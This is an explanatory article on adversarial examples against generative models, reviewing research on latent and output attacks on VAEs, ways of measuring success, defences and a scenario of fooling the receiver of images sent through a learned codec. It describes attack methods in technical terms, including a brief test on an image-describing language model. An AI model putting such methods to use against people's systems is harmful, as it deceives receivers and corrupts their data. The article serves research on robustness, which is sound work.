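# Why attackers would manipulate the outputs of generative models with adversarial examples

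## Classifiers, generative models and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately designed to make a machine-learning model produce a wrong output. Researchers first studied such inputs on classifiers, which sort images or other data into categories. From 2016 they also built them for generative models, which output new or reconstructed data. The benefit of fooling a classifier is easy to see. For example, an intruder can get through a face-recognition gate if the classifier mistakes them for an authorized person. The benefit of manipulating a generative model is less obvious, and depends a good deal on who supplies the model's input and who relies on its output.

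### Classifiers and two definitions

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Formally, it is a function $f: \mathbb{R}^m \to \{1, \dots, k\}$, where $m$ is the number of input values and $k$ is the number of labels. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple numerical operations. Training adjusts the parameters of these operations until the outputs match the labels people gave to a large collection of examples.

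Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" for something quite narrow: a correctly classified image plus a change too small to notice, after which the network gets it wrong. To find one, they chose an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$ and looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that produces that label:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

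The condition on the right keeps every pixel within its valid range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so the attack instead minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's error with respect to $l$, adjusting the weight until the network outputs $l$. This is a targeted attack because it aims at one chosen label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, so it needs only $f(x+r) \neq f(x)$.

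The method worked on every network and image tested. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labeled a set of unrelated pictures "ostrich", although they all looked unaltered. On handwritten digits, the design of the perturbation mattered more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, left the digits hardly readable, yet about half still received the correct label. Designed perturbations of around 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

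Some of the adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues designed for one network also fooled others, so an attacker may not need a copy of the target. When they tested pairs of digit classifiers, examples designed for one classifier caused error rates of 2% to 87% in the other. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that simple linear classifiers are vulnerable as well as deep networks.

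*Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (OpenAI, 2017), by Ian Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, later used a wider definition: any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. This definition doesn't require a small change, or even an ordinary image to start from. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had produced patterns that no person could recognise but that classifiers labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. These "fooling images" are adversarial examples only under the wider definition.

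*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the narrow sense, requiring a natural-looking input that differs only slightly from a real one. But the wide sense suits a study of motives better, because whether an attacker needs to hide the change depends on who will look at the input. One of OpenAI's examples is a stop sign with stickers or paint that passers-by can see, which an autonomous car would take for a yield sign.

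### How generative models encode and produce data

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data (roughly, which faces or sentences are likely) and outputs data that fit it. Many such models can also reconstruct an input, and the earliest attacks exploited that ability.

The simplest design for rebuilding an input is the autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns an input $x$ into a latent representation $z$, a short list of numbers also known as a code. The decoder turns the code back into data, producing the reconstruction $\hat{x} = \text{dec}(\text{enc}(x))$. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, compressed images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to 20 numbers. A code this short cannot hold every detail of an arbitrary image, so training pushes the encoder to keep what distinguishes one digit from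 another and drop the rest. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, point out that this makes the code useful as a compressed file and as a way of removing noise. Because the decoder receives only the code and never the original image, anyone who controls the code also controls the reconstruction.

In an ordinary autoencoder nothing determines where in the space of possible codes the useful ones lie, so a code picked at random will probably decode to rubbish. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, addressed this with the variational autoencoder, or VAE. Its encoder outputs a small cloud of codes for each input, with a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$ for every coordinate $j$, and the decoder works from a random point in that cloud. Training maximises the following quantity over the data:

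$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the distribution of codes for the input $x$, $p(x|z)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to $x$ given the code $z$, and $p(z)$ is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate.

The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]$ is the reconstruction term. It is high when the decoder, working from codes in the cloud, makes the original input probable, so it rewards faithful copies. The other part is a penalty. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another and is zero only when they coincide. For a standard normal $p(z)$ it has a simple form:

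$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)$$

A coordinate with mean 0 and spread 1 has no penalty. Moving its mean to 2 adds a penalty of 2 units, and narrowing its spread to 0.1 adds about 1.8.

These two terms conflict. The reconstruction term alone would give each image its own tight cloud of codes, far from the others, because that makes the image easier to reproduce. The penalty pulls the clouds towards the centre until they overlap and fill the space. After training, a user can therefore draw a random code from the standard normal distribution, decode it and get a plausible new image. Kos and colleagues note that in a well-trained VAE, similar codes also decode to similar outputs. However, neither term explicitly requires inputs that look alike to a person to have similar codes, so an attacker may be able to change an input slightly and get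 a very different code.

*Game of GANs* (2021) describes generative adversarial networks (GANs), which date from 2014, as a contest between two networks. A generator turns random noise into data, while a discriminator learns to tell the generator's output from real examples. Ideally, the discriminator eventually can no longer tell them apart. The word "adversarial" in the name refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples. Because a plain GAN starts from noise, an outsider has no photograph or recording to tamper with. The VAE-GAN, one of the models that Kos and colleagues attacked, does take such an input because it combines the encoder and decoder of a VAE with a discriminator.

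Diffusion models learn to undo noise. *MedIL* (2025), a paper on generating medical images, describes the standard method, in which training adds a little random noise to an image at each of many steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to reverse the steps. The network can then turn fresh noise into a new image. Doing this pixel by pixel takes a lot of computation, so Rombach and colleagues, in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), first trained an autoencoder and ran the diffusion on its codes. Latent diffusion therefore has an encoder at one end and a decoder at the other, and a program that uses it to edit an existing picture first encodes the picture. According to *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the autoencoder's reconstruction quality sets an upper limit on the quality of the images.

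Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, and generate text by repeating that prediction. Their input often includes more than the user's question, such as web pages, documents or, in models that accept several kinds of data, images. Any of this added material may come from a stranger.

### Threat models and the people involved

Whether any of this is dangerous depends on the threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference taxonomy of such attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies them partly by the attacker's knowledge. In white-box attacks the attacker knows everything about the system, while in black-box attacks the attacker knows little or nothing about it and may only be able to send inputs and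 observe outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. White-box assumptions are very strong, and Vassilev and colleagues justify them mainly as a way to test systems against the worst case. They consider black-box attacks the most practical.

An attacker may be able to control a generative system by tampering with its training data, changing the model's parameters, sending it queries, or altering resources, such as documents and web pages, that it reads while it runs. To use an adversarial example, the attacker only needs a way to influence the model's input, either through their own query or through material that somebody else feeds in. They don't need access to training or the ability to change the model.

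An attack on a generative model's output involves an attacker, a user who gives the model its input, and a receiver who relies on the output. The receiver may be a person or a program, and the term "downstream system" covers both. One person can hold two of these roles. For example, someone who compresses a photo archive and opens it years later is both user and receiver. An attacker who holds all three roles has no reason to deceive, because a person who wants a false picture for private use can draw one or ask a model for it. An attack on the output makes sense when the attacker can influence an input but cannot give the receiver the desired output, or when the receiver would trust the output less if it came directly from the attacker.

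As for what attackers want, the NIST taxonomy sorts attacks on generative systems by four objectives:

- **Availability breakdown:** the attacker disrupts other people's access to the system or its outputs.
- **Integrity violation:** the attacker makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce output that suits the attacker.
- **Privacy compromise:** the attacker obtains restricted information, such as training data, model parameters or documents that the system can read.
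- **Misuse enablement:** the attacker gets round restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use.

The first three also apply to predictive systems such as classifiers, while misuse is specific to generative ones. Misuse was called "abuse" in the January 2024 edition, and Vassilev says in SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* (2025) that the new name covers a wider range of exploits. The March 2025 edition was still current on NIST's publication page in November 2026.

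Making a decoder output a picture of the attacker's choosing is an integrity violation by this definition, but the taxonomy's index has no entry for it. "Evasion", its name for attacks that use adversarial examples on deployed models, appears only under predictive AI, where the wrong output is a wrong prediction. The integrity entries for generative AI mostly cover corrupted training data and planted instructions. The category also identifies only which property of the system fails, not who benefits. Vassilev and colleagues do offer one general answer, that people who rely on these systems for research and other work trust them, and an attacker can exploit that trust.

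### From labels to reconstructions, 2013 to 2017

The early attacks on classifiers aimed at the label. In November 2015 Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, aimed at the inside of the network instead. They took a source image $I_s$ and an unrelated guide image $I_g$, and searched for an image $I$ that stays close to the source while producing nearly the same internal activity as the guide:

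$$\min_I \|\phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|I - I_s\|_\infty < \delta$$

The function $\phi_k$ gives the activity of the network's layer $k$, and $\delta$ is the most that any pixel value can change. A limit of 10 on a scale of 255 was usually enough, with negligible visible distortion. Although the search did not use labels, in a test on 100 random pairs the classifier never gave the altered image the source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's. Sabour and colleagues also converted the internal activity back into pictures, and those from the higher layers resembled the guide.

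The altered images were less effective against networks they had not been designed for. On average, these networks misclassified 54% of the images, but they usually did not assign the guide's label consistently. An outsider working from a substitute model could therefore often cause an error, but would be much less reliable at causing the intended one.

Sabour and colleagues needed a separate technique to turn a classifier's internal activity into a picture because classifiers have no decoder. An autoencoder has a built-in decoder. Using its latent representation in place of layer $k$ turns the same search into a latent attack, which makes an input's latent representation match that of a different, chosen input.

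Two groups attacked generative models with adversarial examples at nearly the same time. In December 2016, Tabacof and colleagues wrote that they were "unaware of any attempts" to attack autoencoders and named the work of Sabour's group as the closest to their own. In February 2017, Kos and colleagues also knew of no earlier work that used adversarial inputs against generative models. They described the Tabacof paper as concurrent work that became public shortly after their own early drafts.

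Tabacof and colleagues wanted to know how well autoencoders resist manipulation compared with classifiers, and did not describe anyone who would benefit from such manipulation. Kos and colleagues wanted both a working attack and a plausible scenario in which someone would want to carry it out. They proposed an attacker who changes what the receiver of a compressed image sees.

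## What counts as a successful attack when the output is not a label

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes, which anyone can check, but a reconstruction can be wrong to varying degrees. If an attacker tries to make an autoencoder turn a handwritten 7 into a 0, the output may be a clean 0, a blurred 7, or a shape that some viewers read as a 0 and others as a 6. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* that reconstructions vary continuously. Any change to the input alters the output at least slightly, without a distinct jump like the one between labels. Estimates of how easy these attacks are therefore depend on what researchers count as success, and different groups have used different criteria.

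### A definition that needs a judge

Kos and colleagues kept the idea of a class but applied it to the output. Let $G(x) = \text{dec}(\text{enc}(x))$ be the reconstruction of an image $x$, let $L$ measure the distance between two images, and let $y_t$ be the class the attacker wants. The adversarial example is then the image $x^*$ that solves

$$\min_{x^*} L(x, x^*) \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{Oracle}(G(x^*)) = y_t$$

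The attacker looks for the smallest change to an input that makes an oracle assign the reconstruction to the class the attacker chose. The oracle is anything that can reliably distinguish members of that class from everything else. An attacker who needs only one success can act as the oracle, looking through pairs of altered images and reconstructions and keeping the best, but one who needs thousands has to train a classifier to do this.

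The definition assumes that the attacker has a copy of the model and some examples of the wanted class, and that the model can already reconstruct members of that class well. A decoder trained only on digits is therefore little use for forging a letter of the alphabet. The class can also be a handwriting style. Kos and colleagues suggest that a forger might want the same digit in different handwriting.

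The definition omits two requirements that matter for the later disputes. It requires the smallest change to the input that works but sets no limit on its size, so an adversarial example may look obviously damaged. The reconstruction also only has to belong to the target class, not resemble a particular picture. The definition covers only targeted attacks, but some attackers would settle for any wrong output, and a few want to change the input greatly while leaving the reconstruction unchanged.

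### Three ways to search

A search can't use a yes-or-no test of success to tell which changes bring an attack closer to its goal. Kos and colleagues therefore minimised a weighted sum, $\lambda L(x, x^*) + \mathcal{L}(x^*)$, in which $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the attack still is from its goal and $\lambda$ sets how heavily visible change is penalised. They tried three choices of $\mathcal{L}$, mostly on VAE-GANs.

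For the classifier attack, they left the generative model as it was and trained a small classifier, $f_{\text{class}}$, to read the digit from the code. The attack then minimises this classifier's error with respect to the wanted label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}} = H\big(y_t,\, f_{\text{class}}(\text{enc}(x^*))\big)$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. This turns the task back into the familiar one of fooling a classifier.

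The VAE-loss attack works on the output. The attacker picks a target image $x_t$, computes its reconstruction $\hat{x}_t$, and reuses the VAE's training objective with $\hat{x}_t$ in place of the original image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} = H\big(\hat{x}_t,\, G(x^*)\big) + D_{KL}\big(q(z|x^*)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The latent attack ignores the output and matches the codes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} = \|\text{enc}(x_t) - \text{enc}(x^*)\|_2$$

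On handwritten digits, a wrong label on the code was poor evidence of a wrong picture. The classifier attack succeeded by the old standard, since the classifier had read 98% of codes correctly before the attack and afterward read almost none correctly, nearly always giving the attacker's digit. But many of the reconstructions did not look like that digit. When the attack aimed at 4, most of the outputs resembled a 5, and when Kos and colleagues fed the reconstructions back through the encoder, the classifier read none of them as a 4. Their explanation is that the classifier confidently labels codes unlike any in its training data, and the decoder cannot turn such codes into a plausible digit.

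The latent attack did much better. With the digit 0 as its target, it changed almost every digit. Its average perturbation was about 0.105 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.120 for the classifier attack and 0.131 for the VAE-loss attack. The VAE-loss attack succeeded about as often on digits but took three times as long, because it decodes an image at every step of the search.

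On photographs of street numbers, Kos and colleagues found no setting at which the classifier attack was effective. About 85 of 100 latent attacks produced convincing zeros, compared with about 5 of 100 VAE-loss attacks. On faces, the VAE-loss attack came closer to the target than the latent attack did, with slightly smaller changes.

The figure of 85 comes from judging the pictures by eye. When success was measured automatically, by classifying the re-encoded reconstruction, latent attacks aimed at a zero succeeded in 48% to 71% of cases, depending on the starting digit. The altered inputs should also be checked, because an attack that visibly draws a zero on the input doesn't deceive anyone who looks at it. In a sample of 12 altered street numbers, 11 came out as zeros, but two of the altered inputs already looked like zeros and two more could pass for either the original digit or a zero.

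The choice of target image can matter as much as the method. In one set of latent attacks on handwritten digits, Kos and colleagues aimed at the latent code of a single 8. For eight of the nine starting digits, every attack changed the digit that the classifier read, and none produced an 8. When they aimed at the average code of all the 8s, between 12% and 100% of attacks produced an 8, depending on the starting digit. The single-image attacks were therefore a near-complete success by the untargeted criterion but a complete failure by the targeted one.

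### Why designed changes move the code and random ones do not

As a control, Kos and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits, matched in size to the perturbations of a quick one-step attack on the code classifier. The reconstructions did not change in any significant way. (The perturbations of the slower, optimised attacks were a separate matter, and this control did not match them.)

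A simplified encoder shows why the design of a change matters more than its size. Suppose one coordinate of the code is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels of a digit image, $z = \sum_i w_i x_i$, and every weight is either $+0.05$ or $-0.05$. The attacker changes each pixel by 0.05, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every pixel then contributes $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$ in the same direction, and the coordinate moves by

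$$784 \times 0.0025 = 1.96$$

Codes in a VAE roughly follow a standard normal distribution, so this is a shift of almost two standard deviations, enough to carry an average value to the edge of the usual range. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most contributions cancel, and the typical movement is only

$$\sqrt{784} \times 0.0025 = 0.07$$

Real encoders are approximately linear for small changes to the input. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, base an attack on this approximation, $\mu(x + \varepsilon) \approx \mu(x) + J\varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is the centre of the cloud of codes, $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation, and the Jacobian $J$ is a table of how strongly each pixel affects each coordinate of the code.

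An attacker who wants one particular picture needs a larger perturbation, because they have to set every coordinate of the code, not just one. Each coordinate's shift is proportional to the perturbation. If the code has 20 coordinates and their patterns of weights are uncorrelated, moving all of them by 1.96 takes a perturbation $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ times as large as moving one, or about 0.22 per pixel, which most people would notice. An attacker who only wants to spoil the picture can use the whole perturbation to move the code in whichever direction does the most damage.

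### Success in proportion to distortion

Tabacof and colleagues found much the same in real autoencoders. They used a latent attack that measured the mismatch between codes by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and added a penalty $C\|d\|$ on the perturbation $d$. They set no threshold for success because none was obvious. Instead, for each of 25 pairs of original and target images, they ran the attack at 100 values of $C$ and plotted how close the reconstruction came to the target against how much the input had changed.

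Distortions of the size that misleads a classifier had almost no effect on the reconstructions. With larger distortions, the output approached the target roughly in proportion to the distortion, then levelled off once the two codes matched. Tabacof and colleagues had hoped to find a point where slightly more distortion would bring a sudden large gain, but they did not. They could adjust $C$ by hand to find compromises where the input still resembled the original and the output approached the target, but they judged autoencoders to be much harder to attack than classifiers. Street numbers were easier to attack than handwritten digits, and VAEs were slightly harder to attack than ordinary autoencoders.

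They then ran the same test on classifiers and at first saw a sharp jump. As distortion grew, the probability of the wrong class stayed near zero and then shot up. But a classifier computes its probabilities from unbounded scores in its last layer. Tabacof and colleagues undid that step with the logit, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, and the straight line reappeared. A few values show how the conversion hides it:

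| Logit of the wrong class | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wrong class | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The logit rises in equal steps, while most of the change in probability happens in the middle. With two classes, the label flips at exactly 50%. On this account, classifiers and autoencoders respond similarly to perturbations internally, and part of the difference in difficulty comes from the form of the output. That doesn't help the attacker much, because they still have to move an autoencoder's whole output image most of the way to the target, whereas with a classifier they only need to push one score past another.

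The two groups disagreed about how well attacks on the output work. Tabacof and colleagues found that their attacks only blurred the reconstruction. Kos and colleagues remarked that this sounded like their own VAE-loss attack, which they found very successful, and that the other paper did not give the exact setting. The conflict is smaller than it sounds, because in the tests by Kos's group the VAE-loss attack almost always failed on street numbers, one of the two datasets that Tabacof's group used. The results on handwritten digits still differ. The groups attacked different models, with codes of 20 and 50 numbers, and Kos's group counted any picture of the target digit as a success.

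### Measuring resistance without a threshold

Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, objected to both earlier ways of measuring success. Reading curves by eye gives no number, and a classifier on the codes needs labelled data and tests only whether the output has the right meaning, not whether it looks like the target. They proposed using the area under Tabacof's curve. The horizontal axis runs from 0, an unaltered input, to 1, a change as large as the difference between original and target, which is enough to turn one into the other. The vertical axis runs from 1, where the attack has achieved nothing, to 0, where the output is as close to the target as the model can reconstruct it. The area is multiplied by 100 to give a score. A score near 100 means that hardly any amount of distortion helped the attacker, and a score near 0 means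 that a tiny change was enough. A straight-line trade-off would score 50.

They varied the dataset (digits, street numbers or faces), the model, the length of the code and the target of the attack (code or output), which made 72 combinations. For each one they attacked 20 pairs of images at 51 values of $C$, averaging 128 attempts per value because the codes are partly random. Besides two plain VAEs they tested DRAW, a VAE that paints its picture over a number of steps and can use an attention mechanism to work on one patch at a time. These are the average scores over the three datasets:

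| Model | Attack on the code | Attack on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95 | 47 |

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the repeated steps and the attention mechanism both make DRAW more resistant. The table only partly supports this. An attacker can choose the method, so resistance should be judged by the lower of the two scores. Without attention, 16 steps raise the score against latent attacks from 19 to 75, but the score against output attacks is 26, no better than with a single step. The extra steps help against both attacks only when combined with attention, and the lower score is then 47, while the other is 95.

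The paper gives no reason for the gap between 95 and 47. The latent attack's goal may be too strict, since it tries to match the target's code throughout, although other codes might decode to much the same picture. Alternatively, the search may have failed. These attacks use the gradient to work out how to adjust each pixel, so a model can resist them simply because its gradients are uninformative. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, call this gradient masking. They recount how researchers broke several defences shortly after a leading 2018 conference accepted them, because the defences had relied on gradient masking. Sixteen chained steps could plausibly weaken a gradient in this way, but Gondim-Ribeiro's group did not report a test of either explanation.

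Their overall verdict matched the earlier one. No attack reconstructed the target well without immediately visible distortion of the input.

### Attempts to build resistant models

In *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) mainly illustrate the problem with a perturbed photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman, which a standard VAE reconstructs as an image that looks substantially like the magazine editor Anna Wintour. They explain that such attacks work because a small change to the image can cause a large change in the code, or a small change to the code can cause a large change in the picture. In the extreme case, an encoder that adds almost no noise can behave like a lookup table, where neighbouring codes stand for unrelated images. Noisier codes prevent this because the decoder must then produce similar pictures for all the codes in a neighbourhood.

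Camuto's group turned this intuition into a guarantee. They call a VAE $r$-robust to a perturbation if its reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within distance $r$ of the original one. The margin $R$ is the size of perturbation up to which this holds, and for small perturbations they proved that

$$R \ge \frac{\min_i \sigma_i \;\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J\|_F}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the spread of the code in coordinate $i$, and $p$ is the probability that the reconstruction of the unaltered image falls within $r$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations, and $\|J\|_F$ is the overall size of the Jacobian. The margin is larger when the codes are noisier and smaller when the encoder is more sensitive.

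For the simplified encoder above, with 20 coordinates, $\|J\|_F$ is about 6.3. If the spread is 0.1 and $p$ is 0.9, the guaranteed margin is $0.1 \times 1.28 / 6.3$, or about 0.02. A change of 0.05 in every pixel has a total size of 1.4 in the same units, so the guarantee covers only a small part of what an attacker might try. Raising the spread to 0.5 would raise the margin to 0.1 if $p$ stayed the same, but noisier codes also make worse pictures. Camuto and colleagues found that too much of this regularisation ruins the reconstructions even without an attack. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) directly limits how fast the encoder and decoder can respond to any change. The limited models had larger margins on average than a standard VAE.

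Willetts and colleagues tried to avoid the loss of quality with the Seatbelt-VAE, which combines a penalty on dependence between code coordinates with several layers of codes. On images of chairs and faces, the strongest versions made the attacker's code mismatch about ten million times larger than before. The effect on a downstream system was smaller but easier to interpret. Under attack, the accuracy of a classifier that identified street numbers from the codes fell from 72% to 15% with a standard VAE and from 78% to 57% with the Seatbelt-VAE.

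Later tests did not confirm all of this. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022) tested the same penalty in a VAE with a single layer of codes and saw no consistent benefit, as reported in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*. They compared reconstructions before and after an attack on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The penalty raised the score from 0.36 to 0.46 on handwritten digits but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.42 on pictures of clothing. Their attacks were untargeted and they used different datasets, so these results do not directly refute the earlier ones.

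Kuzina and colleagues' defence leaves the trained model alone and corrects the code afterwards. An altered image still looks like the original, so the codes that could plausibly have produced it should lie near the original's code. The defence uses a random search, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), to move the code towards those values before decoding. This raised the similarity on digits from 0.36 to 0.76 and improved the reconstruction of ordinary images. However, the correction takes hundreds of extra steps per image, and applying it to unattacked digits lowered the accuracy of a classifier that reads their codes from 90% to 76%. Kuzina and colleagues found that attacks that took the defence into account were much harder to construct, but they used only one standard search method and said that stronger ones might do better.

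### How hard the attacks really are

The claim that autoencoders are hard to attack rests largely on small models and on distances between pixels. In a 2021 study, Kuzina's group attacked NVAE, a much larger VAE with many layers of codes, trained on celebrity faces. On a similarity index designed to follow human perception, the altered inputs scored 0.97 to 0.99 against the originals, so they were nearly unchanged. But the reconstructions of the altered and original inputs scored only 0.25 to 0.46 against each other. Attacking the top few layers of the code, which hold the general character of the face, was enough to produce this difference.

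Whether this contradicts Tabacof's group depends on what the attacker needs. The outputs took on the target's hairstyle, smile and face orientation, but they scored at most 0.65 against the target's own reconstruction. The attack succeeds if the attacker only wants a different face, but perhaps only half succeeds if they want a particular one. The experiment also used only 45 altered images, and a statistical test that measures how unusual an image is distinguished them from real photographs.

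More recent work suggests that weak attacks have flattered some models. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, examined how gradients travel through large autoencoders. Some layers pass on almost nothing in certain directions, so the signal that should guide the attack fades on its way back to the pixels. Their remedy is to maximise a product:

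$$D\big(G(x^*), G(x)\big) \cdot \sum_k D\big(h_k(x^*), h_k(x)\big)$$

Here $h_k$ is the activation of layer $k$ and $D$ is a distance measure. When the output's gradient becomes small, the intermediate layers' gradients still guide the search, and the damage to the output so far determines their weight.

The method increased the damage to NVAE by 38% to 57% over earlier attacks with the same limit on pixel changes. The gain on DiffAE, which decodes with a diffusion model, was 14% to 16%. There was little or no gain on two models whose layers pass signals on well, as the explanation predicts. The method also weakened the MCMC defence. When the new attack and the best earlier one both took the defence into account, the new one did up to twice as much damage to NVAE and up to 78% more to a simpler VAE. The defence still reduced the damage overall, as Kuzina's group found, but their tests probably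 overstated how much it helps.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues also tried the method on two models that describe images in text. For one of them, Gemma 3, they used an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to compare the answers before and after the attack on 300 images. Their attack removed more of the original meaning than five earlier methods did. A low similarity score shows that the answer has changed, but not that it has become one an attacker would want.

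Findings also differ on whether robustness reduces output quality. Willetts's group found that their penalty degraded reconstructions in a single-layer VAE. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) reports that further training an existing VAE on perturbed images improved both image quality and resistance to attack. If that result holds against the newer kind of attack, developers would have little reason to leave their encoders vulnerable.

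The strongest recent evidence is about untargeted damage by attackers with full knowledge of the model, and it makes sabotage look easier than the studies of 2016 to 2018 suggested. We can infer much less from it about showing the receiver a chosen picture, which needs a targeted attack. For targeted attacks, there is still no clear counterexample to the rough proportionality that Tabacof's group measured, though the half-converted faces from NVAE come closest.

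## Changing what the receiver of a compressed message sees

Kos and colleagues proposed a scenario in which two people often send each other pictures over a network, using the same VAE to save bandwidth. The sender's software encodes each picture and transmits only the code, which the receiver's software decodes. An attacker wants the receiver to see a picture of the attacker's choosing, and has a copy of the VAE but can't alter the data sent between the two people. The sender likes to share pictures of kittens, so the attacker alters a kitten picture until its code decodes to something else, and shows it to the sender on a web page. When the sender sends the picture to the receiver, the receiver sees something different, such as a request to send money to the attacker's bank account.

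The attacker exploits the receiver's trust in the sender. Most people ignore a stranger's request for money, but this request comes from a friend, who believes they sent a picture of a kitten. A phone call to the friend would expose the trick, so it suits requests that people act on without checking.

The sender and receiver can be the same person at different times, as when someone opens a compressed photo archive years later, perhaps after deleting the originals. Kos and colleagues also mention surveillance systems that compress their video before other programs analyse it. An attacker who controls the decoder's output controls the footage those programs analyse. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the kitten with a contract that turns into a different contract in transmission, an example they called hypothetical. More is at stake with a contract, but the sender still has the original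 text, so the attacker profits only if the receiver pays or ships something before the two sides compare copies.

The argument that someone would want to do this rests on five premises:

1. The sender and receiver share a learned codec.
2. The attacker knows the codec but cannot touch the compressed file on its way.
3. The attacker can supply the picture that the sender encodes.
4. A change that the sender will accept is enough to produce the picture the attacker wants.
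5. Nobody compares the decoded picture with the one that went in.

Kos's group tested only the fourth premise, and only on small images of digits and faces. Whether the other premises hold depends on how people compress and send images in practice.

### A shared codec

A learned codec is an autoencoder with two extra steps. Once the encoder has turned a picture into a code, the codec rounds the numbers in the code and packs them into a file. For the packing it uses a second learned model, which predicts how likely each value is, so that common values take few bits and rare ones take many. Training minimises

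$$R + \lambda D$$

where $R$ is the average number of bits, $D$ is the difference between a picture and its reconstruction, and $\lambda$ sets how much quality counts against file size.

Such codecs were research proposals when Kos and colleagues wrote, but there is now an international standard, JPEG AI, from the committee behind the JPEG format. The committee began the project in 2019 and evaluated 12 candidate codecs in 2022. The international standards body ISO published the core part in September 2025 (ISO, 2025) and added a file format for storing and exchanging the images in April 2026 (ISO, 2026). According to JPEG, the new files are about 30% smaller than those of the best conventional standards at the same perceived quality. The committee's target uses include cloud storage and visual surveillance, which are close to two of the variants Kos's group described.

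The publication of the JPEG AI standard does not show that the codec is in everyday use. JPEG's evidence that it is practical is a proof-of-concept demonstration in which a Huawei phone decoded high-resolution images in real time, and the applications JPEG lists are intended uses. *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI* (Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues, 2024) described the standard as among the first neural-network systems of its kind to be embedded in consumer devices, but the paper was written before ISO published the standard. The first premise, once speculative, is therefore now plausible. Two friends who swap kitten pictures today are still very likely to use a conventional format, which has no learned encoder for the attack to exploit.

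### What the attacker knows and can reach

This attack only makes sense if the attacker cannot alter the file in transit. Otherwise, they could replace it with the compressed version of the picture they want. Encryption between phones and servers makes this restriction realistic.

Chen and Ma (2021) point out in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression* that codec makers usually publish their codecs as open standards because compression has to work across devices from many manufacturers. They assume that an attacker has full access to the model and its parameters, and most later work on codecs does the same.

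That assumption fits the decoder better than the encoder. The core part of the ISO standard specifies how to read a file and rebuild the picture, but leaves encoding to software developers. JPEG supplies reference software with an encoder, but a phone manufacturer may prefer its own. The decoder can vary too, because the standard has three that trade quality against computation. An attacker who wants one exact picture to appear may have to guess both the encoder and the decoder correctly.

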